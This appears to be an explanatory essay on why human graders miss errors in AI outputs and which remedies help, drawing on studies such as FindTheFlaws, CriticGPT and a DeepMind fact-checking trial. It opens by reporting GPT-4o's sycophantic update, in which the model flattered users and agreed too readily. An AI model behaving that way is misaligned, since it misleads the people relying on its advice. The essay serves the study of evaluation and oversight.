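In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI described what had gone wrong that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training. Before the full release, it also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the old version. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for it. OpenAI released the model because the results from users were good, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

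The users may not have made an error. Suppose someone asks whether to leave her job to start a business, and the model praises her plan without mentioning an obvious problem. If she clicks thumbs-up because she likes the reply, her rating is accurate. It counts as a missed error only if OpenAI treats it as a judgement that the advice was sound. As with votes for longer answers, no one can tell from the rating alone whether she was mistaken or wanted something other than sound advice.

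One way to find out would be to ask users again a week later, after showing them a more critical reply to the same question. Users who changed their minds would have been wrong by their own standards, perhaps because praise felt good at the time or because they hadn't thought about the problem. Those who still preferred the flattering reply would disagree with OpenAI about what makes a good answer.

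The expert testers noticed a problem, at least vaguely, but OpenAI made the final mistake of giving their doubts less weight than the users' reactions. In signal detection terms, the testers had some sensitivity to the problem, but OpenAI required stronger evidence to delay the release. Better graders wouldn't have helped much if OpenAI had discounted their warnings too.

That decision could have been reasonable at the time. If some testers feel uneasy about nearly every update, and most updates turn out well, a vague doubt is weak evidence of a problem. To judge whether OpenAI should have acted on the doubts, we would need to know how often testers had raised similar ones about updates that caused no trouble.

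### What case reports leave out

Auditors tend to look where someone already suspects a problem, so they can miss errors elsewhere. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, which made it likely to find tests that reject correct fixes. It was much less likely to find tests that accept broken fixes, because models would usually pass those tests. Wrongly accepting a broken fix is closer to the misses that matter most when people grade AI outputs.

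Hindsight can also make errors look easier to catch than they were. Once someone has seen a working fix fail because of the name `get_annotation`, the flaw is obvious. The developers in 2024 had to notice it among many other details, without knowing whether the problem contained a flaw. An auditor who knows an earlier reviewer missed something may therefore be too quick to blame carelessness.

A fairer audit would choose items at random and hide both the earlier verdicts and the models' results from the auditors. If auditors found flaws in 16 of 100 randomly chosen problems, the true rate would probably lie between 10% and 24%. Researchers could then test whether the original reviewers had lacked time or knowledge by giving the 16 problems, mixed with sound ones, to new reviewers, some with much more time and some with specialist training.

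## Trials of ways to reduce grader error

A developer setting up a new evaluation can avoid paying for the wrong remedy by first finding out why its graders miss errors.

### A test that separates the causes

Planting errors and paying some graders more to catch them is a good start. A fuller test has five parts:

1. Plant known errors of several kinds among right outputs. Some should be plain, such as a figure that contradicts the source on the screen, and some should require a fact or rule that few graders know. If possible, keep them about as rare as real errors, since people miss more of what they seldom see.
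2. Show some outputs twice, far enough apart that graders won't recognise them.
3. Choose half of the graders at random and pay them much more for each planted error they catch, or give them much more time. Record which sources they open and which programs they run, to check that they worked harder.
4. Write a plain and a polished version of each output, with the same claims in both, and show each grader one of them at random.
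5. Include some experts, with the same pay and time limits as everyone else.

The polished version could be dense and include a long list of references, because evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat both as signs of quality, even when the references weren't credible or relevant.

| Result | Cause it supports |
|---|---|
| More pay or time reduces misses without raising false flags | Low effort or too little time |
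| Graders catch a plain error on one showing and miss it on the other | Lapses of attention |
| Polish raises misses at both levels of pay | Systematic bias |
| Polish raises misses only at the lower pay | Low effort, with style as a shortcut |
| Graders miss errors in both styles and at both levels of pay, but experts catch them | Lack of knowledge |
| More pay reduces misses but raises false flags | A response criterion that is too strict |
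| Everyone misses the error | Unclear |

To see how a developer would use the row on polish and systematic bias, suppose that graders miss these shares of the planted errors, and that false flags are the same at both levels of pay:

| | Plain version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pay | 30% | 50% |
| High pay | 20% | 40% |

Polished formatting raises the share of errors that graders miss by 20 percentage points at either level of pay, so it misleads even well-paid graders. Higher pay lowers that share by 10 points with or without the polish, so low effort matters too. If well-paid experts miss only 5% of errors in plain outputs, lack of knowledge probably explains most of the 20% that graders still miss with higher pay and plain formatting. Removing the formatting would help the developer more than raising pay, and would probably be cheaper.

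These shares add up only because polish and pay have independent effects in the example. If expertise also protected graders from polish, so that experts missed only 5% of the polished errors, hiring experts would prevent more misses than either of the other remedies.

The developer would need about 350 verdicts on planted errors at each level of pay to confirm that higher pay reduced the average miss rate across both styles from 40% to 30%. It would need more if each grader gave many of the verdicts, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar.

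Comparing graders at two levels of pay doesn't always show why they miss errors. If the better-paid graders miss just as many, that is informative only if they worked harder. If polished writing misleads graders at both levels of pay, they may be biased, or they may rely on style because they can't check the claims. It is better evidence of bias when experts catch an error in the plain version of an output but miss it in the polished one, because they clearly had the knowledge to catch it.

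Experts may also catch more errors than other graders because they are more suspicious, in which case they will also flag more correct outputs as wrong. If a grader gives different verdicts on the same output when shown it twice, that suggests a lapse only if the error is plain, since a careful grader can change her mind about a close call. When every grader misses an error, the error may be too hard to find in the time allowed, the graders may share a bias, or the answer key may be wrong.

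### Where to get known errors

A developer can create errors or reuse known ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did both at OpenAI for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They asked paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They also collected bugs that graders had noticed during ordinary work.

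The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more serious on average. The reused bugs were more natural, but a person had already caught each of them. Tests with inserted errors can therefore underestimate how well graders do in their normal work, and tests with reused errors can overestimate it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, offer five collections of known errors, most with explanations of what is wrong:

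| Collection | Source of the errors | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own wrong answers | Two clinicians for each question |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-4's drafts, which experts usually revised | Experts, most with PhDs |
| University mathematics and science | Mistakes that GPT-4 inserted into experts' solutions | The researchers |
| Programming problems | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted into working programs | Two programmers, plus automatic tests |
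| Law, surgery and Lojban | AI-written arguments for right and wrong answers | Two or three experts for each sentence |

The graduate-level science errors are useful for testing whether a convincing argument misleads people, because the researchers asked the experts for mistakes subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access. For law, surgery and Lojban, experts judged every sentence, so a developer can check whether a grader found the actual error or rejected the output for the wrong reason.

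The medical collection also shows that a reliable answer key is hard to obtain. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but on 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the exam's official answer. The researchers marked those 97 as unreliable.

After 149 questions, the researchers told the clinicians checking GPT-4's medical answers that it got only 20% of these questions right. After this warning, one clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The rates didn't change for the other clinicians, who shared the second set of reviews. The warning may have helped one clinician trust the AI less, but the later questions were different and may have been easier to judge.

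Planted errors may differ from the errors that matter most. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* that models trained to deceive may make different kinds of mistakes from those in the paper's collections.

### AI help with checking facts

Google DeepMind's trial in *Human-AI Complementarity* tested whether AI help makes people better at checking AI outputs, and which kind of help works best. Raters judged whether a sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate, and they could search the web. Specially trained raters had supplied the answer key for all 1,918 sentences.

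The researchers also trained a model to check the sentences. It split each one into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a judgement. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts, and took the most common judgement as its answer and the share of attempts that agreed as its confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for unaided individual raters.

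The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The model was right on 60.5% of these. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of the model's work or none of it.

The researchers measured both under-reliance and over-reliance on the model. Under-reliance is how often raters were wrong when the model was right. Over-reliance means raters did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. The table gives results for six of the groups. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the trial's regression results.

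| What raters saw | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| All of these, with reasoning and judgement | 86% | about 43% | 69.8% |
| All of these, with confidence too | 84% | about 46% | No clear change |
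| Reasoning for both possible answers (debate) | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Only the quotations clearly improved overall accuracy. The model's reasoning and judgement helped more when they were right but misled raters when they were wrong. Raters also relied too much on a judgement shown with only a confidence score, while a judgement alone had a borderline effect.

Unaided raters from the same pool did much better on the same sentences, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the over-reliance. The model's reasoning seems to have led people away from answers they could have found themselves. Raters also spent longer on each sentence when they had any kind of help, so they weren't simply copying the judgement as quickly as possible. But they may have spent the extra time reading the model's work rather than checking it.

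The findings for search results alone and for debate are less informative because raters may have ignored both. The debate group also had to read twice as much text as any other group, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both answers.

The trial also counted the model as wrong whenever its final judgement was wrong, even if it had found good quotations. That may be why quotations didn't mislead raters in those cases. The researchers mainly reported accuracy, so we can't tell whether the quotations improved raters' sensitivity to errors or changed how readily they objected.

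The best kind of help depends on how often the model is right. Compared with showing raters quotations alone, adding the model's reasoning and judgement raised their accuracy by about 7 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 21 points when it was wrong. If those figures held for other sentences, showing the judgement would improve overall accuracy when the model was right more than about 76% of the time. Raters would still go wrong on more than half of the sentences that the model had misjudged, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could choose help that makes raters miss the model's mistakes.

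### Pay, practice and dividing the work

The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. These raters took longer. Among raters without AI help, accuracy on sentences the model had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the offer. That improvement was barely statistically significant, and overall accuracy didn't clearly rise.

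The bonus didn't reduce over-reliance. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and judgement still did much worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. This suggests that laziness wasn't the main problem. But the bonus may not have been a strong incentive for everyone. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of meeting the target after six ratings but only about a 12% chance after 36, so many people who kept working had little chance of earning it.

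Practice seems to have helped more than pay. In a later round, the researchers invited people from the same pool, many of whom had since done similar work. Without AI help, individual accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, it was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the main comparison. Some of the earlier errors may have come from lack of skill, but accuracy may also have risen because weaker raters were less likely to return.

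The more experienced raters no longer benefited from the quotations. Their accuracy on the difficult sentences fell to 70.0% when they saw the model's full output, including its confidence. Assistance that helps beginners can apparently hinder experienced raters.

The researchers also had the model judge the sentences on which it was confident and people judge the rest. With majority votes from unaided raters, this raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. With quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers credit the quotations for the improvement, but people from earlier rounds could take part in this one, so practice may explain much of it. In the later round, the combined method reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations.

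This division of work does not correct the model's confident mistakes. The model was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of those errors were in sentences that were not sent to human raters, so even perfect raters would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. To find confident mistakes, a developer would also have to send people a random sample of the outputs on which the model is confident. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

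### Models that write critiques

In an earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. They asked writers to include a hard-to-detect flaw in some of the summaries. Other people then looked for flaws, either without help or with eight critiques from the model.

People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. They had no time limit, and the critiques hardly changed how long they took. Many people who missed a flaw alone could presumably recognise it once it was pointed out, so they had the knowledge and were willing to object. The instructions told people to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have made flaws easier to miss.

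The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of objections valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't. But people raised more objections of both kinds with help, about 0.96 valid and 0.39 invalid per summary, compared with 0.62 and 0.23 without it. Developers who used the objections raised with help to correct a model would have more real problems to fix, but also more false ones.

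McAleese and colleagues later trained a stronger model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers give three main reasons, in order of importance: the contractors wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, and some bugs were very hard to find.

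The contractors' reviews were short, so they may have stopped searching too soon, though 50 minutes doesn't suggest carelessness. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because a task wasn't in English or didn't work. Some contractors therefore reviewed code that they didn't know enough to judge. An "I can't tell" button won't help much if graders rarely use it.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it wrote reviews as thorough as its own. Those reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by people working alone. Contractors often deleted its suggestions, so they did some checking.

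In another test, CriticGPT reviewed training data that one grader had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, another grader gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and it probably flagged bad answers more often, so these percentages don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, no more than the second graders found. CriticGPT was at least useful for choosing which answers to check again.

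By 2025, models were finding many errors that individual experts missed. On the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, the best model identified 80% of the errors, compared with 34% for one clinician. Models and experts both did worse on programming arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these, and programmers in 26%. This weakness matters for critiques because, if a critique describes the wrong bug, a grader may check for it, find nothing, and accept a program that has a different bug.

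A critic that always looks for flaws tends to make people flag errors that aren't there. An assistant that can call an output accurate, such as the fact-checking model, can also make them miss real errors. Neither OpenAI experiment tested whether training on the improved judgements would produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the training data.

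### Answering before seeing the AI's view

A developer can also delay the AI's help so that people think for themselves first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

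Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | Immediate suggestion | Delayed or optional suggestion | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
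| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Delaying the AI's suggestion or making it optional helped people resist wrong advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have made slightly less use of right advice. When the AI was wrong, they still did worse than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ reliably, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than waiting or clicking a button.

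Participants rated the designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference could be chance. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer shouldn't choose a grading tool by asking graders which one they prefer.

Buçinca and colleagues didn't list time among their performance measures, but a 30-second wait on each of 13 questions alone adds six and a half minutes. Answering first could add more time in grading, because a grader has to do the whole check before she gets any help.

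A quick first guess may not be enough to protect graders. Participants in the experiment on law, surgery and Lojban made one and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a way to measure how far AI advice changes a considered judgement. Twelve experts scored teaching videos alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

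This design lets a researcher distinguish an expert who never noticed a problem from one who noticed it and then deferred to the AI. The experts' first scores can also serve as an answer key that the AI hasn't influenced. But with 26 planted errors, a researcher could detect only large differences between kinds of error.

### Changing who does what

The table matches remedies to causes and shows which remedies researchers have tested on AI outputs and which we can only infer from other results.

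| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations without the AI's judgement | Too little time or skill | Tested on AI outputs; helped raters early on but not after practice |
| AI-written critiques | Incomplete search and lack of knowledge | Tested on AI outputs |
| Answering before seeing AI advice | Automation bias | Tested on choices about meals |
| Separating judging from correcting | Low effort | Inferred |
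| Several independent graders | Lapses and individual mistakes | Tested on AI outputs |
| Weighting by graders' confidence | Differences in knowledge | Inferred |
| Expert review of selected outputs | Lack of knowledge | Inferred, though selecting outputs for ordinary raters has worked |

Separating judging from correcting should remove the extra work that discouraged objections in the emissions experiment, but the experiment didn't test this change. The change also wouldn't help graders who skip outputs for other reasons.

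In the DeepMind trial, individual raters who saw quotations were right about the 280 difficult sentences 75.1% of the time, and a majority of them was right 84.5% of the time. Five raters with that individual accuracy would reach about 90% by majority vote if their mistakes were independent and every sentence were equally hard. The shortfall suggests that some sentences misled many raters at once, though an expert might still get those sentences right.

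Giving confident graders more weight works only if they are right more often. The DeepMind researchers asked raters how confident they were but didn't use the answers. They used the model's confidence instead, after checking that the model was usually right when it was confident. Human confidence could be a worse guide when outputs are persuasive, since Wen and colleagues' graders were more often certain of wrong verdicts after the model was trained with RLHF. A developer could plant errors to check whether confident graders catch more of them before giving their verdicts more weight.

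Having experts review every output is too expensive. An AI can choose which ones they see, but its false alarms can waste their time. MagicSchool AI, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses AI evaluators to look for failures among millions of messages a month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that at first only 0.6% of the evaluators' flags were correct. A human analyst would have had to read about 170 flagged messages to find one real failure, and someone who sees that many false alarms may well start to dismiss every flag.

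After the company revised the evaluators, 49% of their flags were correct, and they still caught every egregious failure in its tests. These are the company's own figures, and it designed the test cases to be unmistakable. Each evaluator was tested on 12 to 79 of them. At 95% confidence, an evaluator that caught all 12 could still miss up to 22% of such failures, and one that caught all 79 could miss nearly 4%. Subtle failures are harder to catch, so the company would need to plant some of those too before relying on the evaluators to decide what its analysts read.
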